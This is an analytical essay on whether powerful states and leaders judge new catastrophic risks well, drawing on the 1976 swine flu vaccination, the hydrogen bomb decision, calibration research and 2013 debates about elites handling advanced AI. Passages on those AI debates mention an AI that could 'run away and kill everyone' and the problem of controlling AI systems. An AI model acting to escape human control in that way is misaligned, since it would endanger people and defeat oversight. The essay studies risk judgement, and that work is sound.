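# Do powerful states and leaders judge new catastrophic technological risks well?

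## What does the question mean, and how can judgement about a catastrophe be measured?

Governments make many of the decisions about dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, and some of those dangers are new to everyone in office. US President Gerald Ford faced one in March 1976. A new strain of swine influenza had appeared, and federal health officials thought it might conceivably kill on the scale of the 1918 pandemic, the worst influenza on record. They wanted to vaccinate the whole population before the end of the year. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what followed. Ford's advisers told him that such a pandemic was "possible" and its probability "unknown". Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused to give a figure, though he once offered "one to 99". On 24 March Ford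 asked a meeting of scientists for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He announced the programme that day.

The pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the campaign to investigate reports of a serious side effect. Much of Washington came to remember the affair as a fiasco, but whether Ford judged the danger badly is a separate and harder question.

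The general question is whether powerful people and states judge novel catastrophic risks well. A novel catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or ruin people on a very large scale and with which decision-makers have little or no direct experience. Pandemic influenza came close to this in 1976, when Cooper knew about the 1918 pandemic mainly from stories told by his father, a physician. Writers on artificial intelligence argued over one form of the question in 2013, whether the world's elites would handle that technology sensibly, but the general question applies equally to nuclear weapons and new diseases.

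Sound judgement requires beliefs about the danger that fit the evidence available at the time, and a choice that follows sensibly from those beliefs and the decision-maker's aims. The early history of the hydrogen bomb shows why both are necessary. In October 1949 a committee of scientists advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to build the weapon. *Hydrogen Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) reports that the committee gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of success within five years, but advised against an all-out programme because the weapon would carry the extermination of civilians further than the atomic bomb had. President Truman went ahead in January 1950. The technical forecast held up, as the first device exploded in November 1952 and a version that an aircraft could carry followed in March 1954. But somebody who accepted the committee's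 odds could still side with Truman if they feared a Soviet lead more than they feared the weapon. Truman also couldn't simply defer to eminent scientists, because they disagreed. A memorandum to him in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes several scientists as "missionaries" for the project and notes that equally distinguished people opposed it.

### Power, wealth and the quality of government

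The word "power" covers two things. A person's political power is the authority to take binding decisions for a state, while a state's power is its ability to impose its will on others. The two do not always go together. A small country's prime minister may control parliament but have almost no influence abroad, and a very powerful state may divide authority among so many offices that no single person holds much of it. Ford, for example, needed Congress to approve $135 million before his programme could start.

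A state's power also differs from its wealth. The Lowy Institute's *Asia Power Index* (2025), which is meant to measure the capacity to shape the external environment, ranks Russia fifth of 27 countries and territories, with a score of 32.1, and New Zealand thirteenth, with 16.8. The index covers only power in Asia, so it probably understates Russia's, which lies partly in Europe and in its nuclear arsenal. Yet New Zealand is much richer per person. Its output per person in 2024 was about $48,700, compared with about $15,000 in Russia, according to World Bank figures republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for New Zealand* and *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Russian Federation*). These figures are in current dollars and don't adjust for Russia's lower prices, but prices alone can't explain a threefold gap.

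The World Bank measures the quality of a country's government separately in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), which score over 200 economies on six dimensions: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. The scores combine 35 sources of data on how households, firms and experts perceive a government. A country's wealth may influence these perceptions, since people who see good roads and full shops may think the government is more competent than it is.

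None of these six dimensions is sound judgement either. The nearest, government effectiveness, is closer to state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides. A capable state can carry out a poor decision well. The swine flu programme reached twice as many civilians as any earlier influenza campaign had in a season, and Neustadt and Fineberg credit it with the best disease surveillance system the country had yet had. These achievements are evidence of American state capacity in 1976, but not of whether the country needed the vaccine.

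### Why outcomes are poor evidence of judgement

If the pandemic had arrived, the same decision on the same information would have made Ford look farsighted. The quality of his choice in March did not depend on what the virus did in the autumn, but people find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated the thinking as better when things turned out well. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, who each saw the same decision with both endings, and some of them remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer and colleagues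 reran that experiment with 692 people, did not show anyone both endings, and found the same bias.

Outcomes provide some evidence about the quality of decisions. Baron and Hershey argue that an observer who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect a bad decision somewhere. But when disasters are rare, a disaster is much stronger evidence about a leader's judgement than the absence of one. Suppose that careful leaders meet a disaster in one case out of 1,000 and careless leaders in three out of 1,000, and that an observer starts with no idea which kind of leader is in office. A disaster raises the probability that the leader is careless from 50% to 75%, while a period without one raises the probability that the leader is careful only to 50.05%. Years of safety are therefore almost worthless as proof of good judgement, although most leaders have no other record.

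The usual remedy is to look at many judgements together. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman considers a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. Friedman points out that the general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and we cannot tell which from one battle. If generals had given themselves a 70% chance in a hundred battles, we could check whether they won about seventy. This is seldom possible in national security, because the important events are rare, officials don't often state their uncertainty explicitly, and the most important judgements are often secret. No such count could test Cooper's "one to 99", because every outcome is consistent with it.

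Where counting fails, an observer can still examine how a leader reached a decision. Neustadt and Fineberg do this for Ford. His health officials presented making the vaccine and giving it to the public as one decision, although he could have ordered the vaccine at once and waited for evidence of spread before using it. A White House aide suggested this, but dropped the idea when an official told him that the virus would travel too fast by jet. No one warned Ford about serious side effects or raised the question of who would insure the manufacturers. His aides later said that some of these problems were unforeseeable. Neustadt and Fineberg tend to disagree, and argue that staff who looked hard enough could have found signs of each. Their verdict can be disputed, but it concerns what people could have known in March 1976, so it would still hold if millions had fallen ill that winter.

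### Calibration and the Brier score

When someone states enough probabilities, we can measure their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If they are well calibrated, about 90% of the claims to which they give a 90% probability will prove true. If fewer than that do, they are overconfident.

The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. If a person gives 90% to each of ten statements and six are true, the squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01 for each true statement and 0.9² = 0.81 for each false one. The score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The table compares that with what the same person would have scored by giving all ten statements 60% or 50%.

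| Probability given to all ten | Squared gap, six true statements | Squared gap, four false statements | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Most of the security officials Friedman surveyed scored higher, which means they did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

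If a person gives every statement the probability p, and a share q of the statements proves true, the score equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration and is zero when p equals q. The second depends only on the questions. In the example, the second term is 0.24, and the overconfident person's poor calibration adds 0.09. Because of the second term, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores from different sets of events. A president who answers hard questions may score worse than a student who answers easy ones and still be the better judge.

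Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, devised the score for forecasts of rain. He wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster who tries to beat the score by giving only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". His original scale runs from 0 to 2 because it counts the gap for rain and the gap for no rain separately. For yes-or-no questions, halving his figures gives the modern ones. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

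Calibration alone is not enough. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better. The forecaster in the example scored 0.19 by separating the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well.

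The score works less well for catastrophes than for rain, because it barely separates a leader who gives a rare danger the right probability from one who denies it. Suppose that one in a hundred dangers of some kind comes to pass. A leader who gives each of them a 1% chance will score 0.0099 on average. A leader who gives them no chance will score 0.0100, despite having dismissed something that could kill millions.

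### Wrong in either direction

A leader can make a false positive error, believing in a danger that doesn't exist, or a false negative error, missing one that does. In 2002 US intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to make centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and Friedman treats this as a case where analysts considered one hypothesis when they should have considered several. Truman made the opposite error. He expected the Soviet Union to need decades to test an atomic bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but it tested one in August 1949.

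Both errors lead to lost lives or money, and a leader who guards against one becomes more prone to the other. Which error to guard against more depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the probability is 2% each time, a leader is right to take the precaution every time, even though there will be about 49 false alarms for every real emergency. Ford reasoned similarly, telling Neustadt and Fineberg that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution". He may not have held a false belief either. He said publicly that nobody knew how serious the threat was, and the fact that no pandemic arrived does not show that one was impossible.

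The calculation omits the harm that precautions can do and the public trust that repeated alarms wear down. Political rewards also don't match it. One participant recalled telling Ford that he could not win, because without a pandemic many people would have sore arms in October, and with one, nothing he had done would look like enough.

### Four kinds of evidence

Experiments on individuals give the best evidence about causes, because a researcher can assign people at random to different conditions and attribute any difference between the groups to the condition. But researchers can't assign political power at random. If politicians judge differently from other people, the reason may be a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from who gains power rather than from what power does to them. The tasks are also very different from real decisions. Friedman asked officials, for instance,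 whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and he acknowledges that people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. He treats his results as a measure of intuition, which is one of several inputs to policy.

Scored forecasts are closer to the work of government, because they concern real events and the forecaster cannot revise them afterwards. But they need questions with a clear answer and a near date, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Forecasts of a catastrophe that may come once in a century, or never, cannot be scored in time. Good scores on ordinary questions are therefore evidence of good judgement about catastrophes only if the skill carries over, and the scores alone cannot show whether it does.

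Comparisons between countries deal with real dangers and deaths, but the results reflect a mixture of judgement, state capacity and luck. Luck includes geography, such as New Zealand's position as a group of remote islands. There are also very few powerful states to compare. In the Lowy Institute's power ranking, the United States scores 80.5, China 73.7 and India, in third place, only 40.0, so any claim about how the most powerful states behave may rest on two countries.

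Historical cases are the only evidence on leaders who faced a novel catastrophic risk and had the power to act on it. They can show what a leader knew, whom he asked and which options he never saw, but not what would have happened had he chosen otherwise. The choice of cases is also skewed, because governments seldom set up inquiries into policies that ended well. Neustadt and Fineberg sought at least three accounts of every meeting, preferably five, and still warned that they were selecting among imperfect recollections with hindsight. One of the experts at Ford's meeting told them he regretted not having said that the country should wait until it was sure of a real threat, but by then he knew that the pandemic had not come.

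## Why might the powerful judge new dangers better than others, and why might they judge worse?

No kind of evidence directly settles whether the powerful judge new dangers well, so it matters what we have reason to expect before looking at the evidence. In *Elites and AI*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine", without the special efforts that some safety researchers thought necessary. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. He warned that the collection represented no particular group and was not strong evidence about the truth. It is more useful as a source of arguments, many of which apply equally to a new virus or weapon.

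### The case for trusting the powerful

Despite his pessimism, Muehlhauser also set out an "argument for hope", whose structure came from Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. Muehlhauser didn't endorse the argument and said that Shulman didn't necessarily endorse the details. The argument has three steps. AI will probably give visible signals before it becomes dangerous, because new ideas take years to refine and performance mostly improves smoothly. Elites who see the signals will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. These measures will be enough, partly because leaders can identify the best experts by simple markers such as Nobel prizes.

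The argument needs all three steps. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be about half (0.8³ = 0.51). Muehlhauser thought there was more than a 10% chance that there would be no visible signals. He also thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably fall short.

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser that "the people with the most power tend to be the most rational people", and he expected the tendency to strengthen. He argued that efficient markets leave less and less to chance, so wealth moves towards rational people and brings them political influence. He thought the claim much less true of 1950 than of his own time. He admitted that he was blurring two skills, getting what one wants in the near term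 and thinking well about remote questions, but he believed that they overlap a good deal. His critics replied that a powerful person has shown a talent for gaining power, which may have little to do with the talent needed to judge new dangers.

Leaders may also judge new dangers better because they are better informed than a well-read citizen, even if they are no cleverer. Their advisers listen to scientists, and Sinick expected concern about AI to spread through the scientific community long before the danger was close.

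The powerful also have a personal stake in survival. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, compared AI with the atomic bomb. If Germany had built the bomb first and taken over the world, somebody would have benefited, but nobody benefits if AI "runs away and kills everyone". Sinick agreed that even a leader who cares nothing for future generations has reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill people now alive. But this motive is weakened because a country that takes a precaution bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Selfish leaders may therefore wait for others to act, even when they judge the danger correctly.

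The computer scientist Paul Christiano was optimistic for a different reason. He expected each difficult problem of controlling AI to follow slightly easier ones, where failure would do slightly less harm. Developers would have strong incentives to solve these easier problems, since a system that nobody can control is of little use, and serious observers would see what was coming well in advance. If he is right, leaders won't need good judgement about novel catastrophic risks, because the danger will no longer be novel when it becomes catastrophic. The argument works for dangers that grow in small steps, but much less well for a virus that appears in one season. Christiano also listed ways his picture of AI could be wrong.

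### An argument for deference

In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He looks for signs of trustworthiness that many people would accept, such as IQ, academic or business success, and success in any fierce competition that rewards accurate predictions and good decisions. One of his possible coalitions includes 100 heads of state, along with leading academics and business people.

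Beckstead concedes that elites are often wrong, but argues that this gives you no reason to trust your own opinion unless you have evidence that you do better. If different people make different mistakes, combining their views cancels some of the errors, and Beckstead cites a 1989 review which found that combining forecasts substantially improves accuracy. He also thinks that people who act on foolish beliefs tend to suffer for it, so that better ideas spread.

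These reasons support a leader who consults widely much more than they support a leader's private opinion, because one person's mistakes aren't offset by anyone else's. Beckstead also expects people to try harder to be accurate when mistakes would harm them, and less hard when the rewards are far off. A rare catastrophe would be very harmful but is probably far off. He also doubts that people try very hard to hold correct political views, which weakens the case for trusting a group that includes 100 heads of state.

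Wei Dai, a cryptographer, objected that decision-makers may never hear what the experts really think. His example was a system to prevent copying of Blu-ray discs. By his account, pieced together from published reports, the companies behind the format paid several million dollars for the system, and one analyst expected it to hold for ten years. Somebody broke it within about a month of the release of the first protected discs. Dai believed that most cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless. But the sellers had no reason to tell their customers this, and outside consultants who could not break the system themselves would have been embarrassed to report that somebody else probably could.

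Dai proposed that the executives ask whether they would have received the same reassuring reports if the system had been weak. If so, the reports were almost no evidence that it was strong. Beckstead replied that the executives lacked access to the relevant experts, and that his method could still give them the wrong answer. He recommended extreme modesty for people in that position. A president has the same problem whenever advisers have reasons to leave something out.

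### Selection for other things, and short terms

People may also gain power for reasons that have nothing to do with judgement. Someone must want high office badly enough to spend years pursuing it, and a party or ruler choosing a successor may value loyalty above independent thinking. Even if politicians are more able than the people they govern, which is an empirical question, selecting people for ambition and loyalty could weaken the advantage that Sinick expected.

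Terms of office also give leaders little reason to spend time forming accurate beliefs about rare disasters, though this doesn't make their beliefs false. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance that it happens within a century is 63%, but the chance that it happens within a particular four-year term is only 3.9%. A leader who refuses to pay for precautions will get through the term without a disaster about 96 times in 100, while one who does pay will bear the cost for certain.

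Two of the pessimists Muehlhauser quotes thought the timing would be bad whoever was in charge. Ken Taylor, a Stanford philosopher, pointed out that nuclear technology "evolved in a time of war", when people were unlikely to use it well, and he expected superhuman AI to arrive in similarly poor conditions. Dai predicted that elites would make a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. Sinick drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, because states had built more than 10,000 of them and used only two. He later examined the historical record case by case.

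### A chain of weak links

Sinick's argument from ability works only if the powerful are more able than other people and ability improves judgement of new dangers. Even if both are true, the advantage may be tiny. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose, using invented figures, that power has a correlation of 0.3 with general ability, and that general ability has a correlation of 0.3 with judgement of new risks.

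Suppose the correlation between power and ability is 0.3, and so is the correlation between ability and judgement. If power is connected to judgement only through ability, the correlation between power and judgement is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Someone one standard deviation (a unit of how widely people vary) above average in power would then be, on average, 0.09 standard deviations above average in judgement. Suppose also that these qualities follow bell curves. Leaders four standard deviations above average in power, more powerful than all but about one person in 30,000, would on average be only 0.36 standard deviations above the mean in judgement, which is better than about 64% of people.

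The table shows how the result changes with stronger links.

| Correlation at each link | Correlation between power and judgement | Chance that the more powerful of two people is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 66% |

A weak chain still leaves the powerful slightly better judges than others, but other influences can add to this advantage or cancel it. Suppose that power also has a correlation of 0.3 with a taste for risk, and that a taste for risk has a correlation of −0.4 with judgement and none with ability. This second path contributes −0.12, which brings the total to −0.03. Good briefings could push the total back above zero. The disagreement with Sinick is therefore largely about the sizes of these effects, and above all about how much general ability helps with an unfamiliar danger.

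### When success is a sign of poor judgement

A taste for risk might help someone's career even if it harms their judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a worse forecaster than someone who doesn't. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the evidence will seldom predict one, while someone who overreacts to hunches will predict them often and sometimes be right.

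In an invented example, an economy has five crashes in 100 years. A careful forecaster predicts two crashes and gets one right, making five errors: one false alarm and four missed crashes. A rash forecaster predicts 40 and gets three right, making 39 errors: 37 false alarms and two missed crashes. Anyone who remembers only the successes will prefer the rash forecaster, who had three to the careful forecaster's one.

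Denrell and Fang tested the idea on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasts. The survey covered roughly 50 economists, and the test used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst who predicted extreme outcomes correctly most often, six times, was the least accurate overall. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that this analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

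Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast came closest to the outcome in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited an intuition he formed after visiting a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

Three years of forecasts by one group of economists is limited evidence, although *Predicting the Next Big Thing* also reports two laboratory experiments with consistent results. The economists were also not competing for office. But Fang warned that organisations may promote managers who made a series of overconfident, extreme predictions, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

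Politics could work in the same way. Suppose that 100 politicians out of 1,000 stake their careers on gambles. Ten of them win and reach the top, and the other 90 disappear from public life. Of the 900 cautious politicians, nine reach the top. Ten of the 19 leaders are then gamblers, though only a tenth of the politicians were, and each of the ten has a career that seems to show that gambling works. Beckstead uses a similar comparison to explain why the most successful people are often unconventional. The gamblers who earned the most may have used the riskiest strategies, but so did those who lost the most. His point also makes business success weaker evidence of trustworthiness.

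Luck can decide who wins even when the contenders have no taste for risk. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) discusses a 1977 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which competition has already removed the less able. Those who remain are all highly skilled, and the differences between them mostly reflect chance. Under that model, a head of government may well be more skilled than the average citizen, but there is little reason to think they are more skilled than the rivals they defeated.

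Denrell and Fang measure accuracy, but a missed catastrophe can do far more harm than a false alarm, as Ford recognised in 1976. If a missed crash in the example does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the careful forecaster's errors do 401 units of harm and the rash forecaster's do 237. But a leader who rose by taking risks may be more inclined to bet that a danger will never arrive, and in that case the same temperament leads to missed disasters.

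### Leaders who see the danger and race anyway

Better judgement might not produce better decisions, although the arguments so far assume that it would. The economist James Miller describes such a case in a passage from *Singularity Rising* that Muehlhauser quotes. Suppose that the American and Chinese militaries both want to build superhuman AI, and each can go slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes it less likely that the AI will destroy humanity, but the first country to build an obedient one gains control of everything, including the power to shut down its rival's project. Each may then prefer to go quickly whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

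Invented numbers can illustrate the trap. Suppose two countries each value winning at 100, a rival's victory at 20 and the destruction of humanity at 0. The chance of destruction is 5% if both go slowly, 15% if only one hurries and 30% if both do. If humanity survives, countries moving at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a country that hurries alone has a 90% chance of winning. If both go slowly, each country's expected value is 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57.

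| Expected value to one country | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 57 | 24 |
| It goes quickly | 78 | 42 |

Going quickly is better in both columns, so both countries hurry. Each ends up with 42 instead of 57, and the chance of destruction is 30% instead of 5%. Both leaders could know every number in the example exactly and still race, so better judgement of the danger would change nothing. It might help if each country could check that the other was going slowly and respond if it wasn't.

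Robin Hanson, also an economist, called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", but Muehlhauser notes that Hanson gave no reasons. One assumption that matters a great deal is how bad it would be to lose. If a country values its rival's victory at 80 instead of 20, and nothing else changes, going slowly becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It scores 86 against 83 if the rival goes slowly, and 70 against 63 if the rival hurries. Leaders who see the technical danger clearly but exaggerate the threat from a rival could therefore enter a race unnecessarily. To avoid that, they would need to judge the rival's intentions better. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb was based partly on this kind of fear of a rival.

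States do not always race. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for others. In his account, the government realised that such weapons would be hard to create but easy for hostile states or terrorists to copy. A lead would not have lasted, so winning that race was worth much less than in Miller's example.

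Miller thought that private investors could face a similar temptation. He imagined a racehorse with poor odds, in a race where the world ends if that horse loses. A gambler should bet everything on it, because the bet will either pay off or cease to matter. Investors in a dangerous AI may likewise disregard the outcomes in which it destroys everyone, because their money would then be worthless whether or not they had invested it. This reasoning assumes that each investor's contribution is too small to change the chance of disaster, which isn't true of a government that decides whether the whole project goes ahead.

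### What each side should expect to find

If people gain power mainly through ability, politicians and officials should outperform ordinary people when researchers ask both groups the same questions, including unfamiliar ones. Their skill in one field should also carry over to new dangers. If ability has little to do with gaining power, or skill carries over poorly, their advantage should be small or absent. If success favours lucky risk-takers, the powerful should be more overconfident than others.

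A survey is a poor test of whether leaders are better informed, because officials answer it without the briefings they would get before a real decision. If leaders do have that advantage, records of real decisions should show that they heard the best available experts and changed their plans in response. Dai's objection implies that the records will often show experts had serious doubts that never reached the person deciding. If survival is a strong motive, the records should show leaders taking more care over nuclear war, which could kill them, than over dangers from which wealth or distance protects them. If short terms in office matter more, they should show leaders taking precautions mostly after a disaster or a near miss.

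Comparisons between states are harder to interpret. Sinick expected the most powerful countries to have the most rational leadership, so they should handle new dangers better even after allowing for their greater state capacity. Under the race argument, powerful states could do worse even with equally good leaders, because only they can hope to win. Researchers can test this argument in archives. If it is right, leaders who pressed ahead should have described the danger accurately in their private papers and given fear of a rival as their reason for continuing.

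## Do politicians and security officials judge better than ordinary people?

Male politicians in Sweden have scored above average on tests of ability, as would be expected if ability helped them reach office. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked Swedish election records from 1982 to 2010 to the tests that young men took before military service. A written test measured general intelligence, and psychologists interviewed men with average or better results to assess their leadership potential. Men who ran for a municipal council and lost had scored slightly above the average for all men. Elected councillors had scored higher, mayors higher still, and members of parliament highest. The average MP scored 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the written test, which is better than about 80% of men if the scores follow a bell curve.

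Nearly all the men took the tests at 18 or 19, so high office can't have raised their scores, and the difference comes from who becomes a politician. Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by 70% of the gap between politicians and the whole population, so family advantages explain only part of the difference. But politicians' scores were not exceptional for a demanding job. Mayors scored the same as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, and doctors did better than both on the written test. The test results cover only men born between 1951 and 1980, but a measure of earning power that includes women shows the same pattern. Dal Bó and colleagues caution that conclusions from one country don't extend to the rest of the world, and Sweden has been stable and fully democratic for a century.

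A conscript's score shows how well he solved problems at 18, but not whether he will listen to people who disagree with him at 50 or how much he will know about viruses, both of which matter for forecasting. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts of world events. Cognitive ability predicted accuracy, but so did political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in a team.

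Swedish politicians' advantage in ability may therefore give them a much smaller advantage in judgement. If ability has a correlation of 0.3 with judgement of new risks (the invented figure used earlier), and politicians differ from other people in no other relevant way, an advantage of 0.84 standard deviations in ability becomes one of 0.25 in judgement. The average MP would then judge new risks better than about 60% of men.

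### Security officials who claim too much certainty

Friedman's survey of national security officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measures judgement more directly. It covers 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 assessments between 2015 and 2023. They were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, where officers normally go when they reach the rank of colonel. About a quarter were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the results don't depend on a few keen volunteers.

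Officials in each survey estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether more than thirty countries had joined China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of investment abroad. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% or 58% of the time. The table uses the Brier score formula to show how much this overconfidence worsened their scores. The last column gives the score they would have had if they had moved their answers towards 60% for likely statements and 40% for unlikely ones, as Friedman advised.

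| Probability that officials gave | Share of these statements that were true | Brier score | Score if they had said 60% (or 40% in the first row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 62% | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The officials knew something about the subjects, since statements they thought likely were true more often than statements they thought unlikely. But they were so overconfident that they lost the benefit of this knowledge. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Sixteen per cent did worse than the expected score for choosing probabilities at random. When officials gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

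Ordinary people were similarly overconfident. Friedman compared the officials with 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The online group took the same survey as one of the War College classes. In both groups, statements given an 80% chance of being true were true 55% of the time. Statements given a 95% chance were true 62% of the time for the officials and 55% for the online group. The officials may still have known more, because two people can be equally overconfident even if one knows much more than the other. But despite years of professional experience, they had not learned how far to trust their knowledge. Friedman credits Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues with the theory, published in 2013, that overconfidence is a bias elites are especially likely to share with other people.

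Officials from the United States, the most powerful state, did no better than those from other countries. They were slightly more overconfident, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, though Friedman thinks the survey's use of English may explain this. Men and women performed similarly, as did soldiers and civilians.

### The way the question is put

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe the statements he gave them. He asked some officials to estimate the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them.

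Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, or that they tend to agree with the statements they are asked about. He thinks the bias may help explain why governments exaggerate threats.

The bias can make officials either too worried or not worried enough about a new technology. An official asked for the chance that a new virus is dangerous may give too high a figure, but so may one asked for the chance that it is safe. Whoever words the question for a president can therefore push the answer in either direction. Friedman proposes making analysts divide the probability among several explanations, so that their estimates have to add up to 100%.

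### What a quick survey leaves out

Friedman accepts that quick survey answers measure only intuition, but argues that first impressions influence later thinking even when people deliberate. He also points out that leaders often don't deliberate. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on their intuition that the US military could easily stabilise the country.

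The heavy use of factual questions is less of a weakness than it seems, because the officials were even more overconfident about the roughly 2,500 forecasts Friedman included, although those may have been harder. Unfamiliarity with numbers doesn't explain the overconfidence either, because some officials answered in the verbal terms that US intelligence agencies use, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

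Group discussion might correct these errors, but Friedman cites research in which it preserved individual biases or made them worse, particularly when group members already agreed. He surveyed individuals, so his results don't show how discussion in a cabinet would affect such errors.

### Two minutes of training

Overconfidence was easy to reduce. At the start of some surveys, Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier officials had been, with a graph of their results. They spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen it (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from less extreme answers.

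The trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time. They also took the survey immediately after reading the warning, so nobody knows whether it still made them more careful a month later. Friedman recommends repeated surveys to find out, and says that even if the effect is short-lived, organisations could use it by giving the warning whenever analysts make a judgement.

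The warning taught officials to be less certain, and this would be a mistake for anyone who was already too cautious.

### Canadian analysts with the opposite fault

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts made for their government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa, and their forecasts included whether particular countries would start a war within six months. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, and two outside experts later determined what had happened.

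About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the mean Brier score was 0.074. The questions differed from Friedman's, so setting this figure beside his 0.280 would be misleading. A better comparison is with what somebody could have scored without telling one Canadian case from another. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty of the events − discrimination + miscalibration

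0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency as the probability would have scored 0.240, where lower scores are better. The analysts' ability to separate events that would happen from events that wouldn't reduced this by 0.182, and their poor calibration raised it by only 0.016. They were underconfident, so events they thought likely happened even more often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened even less often.

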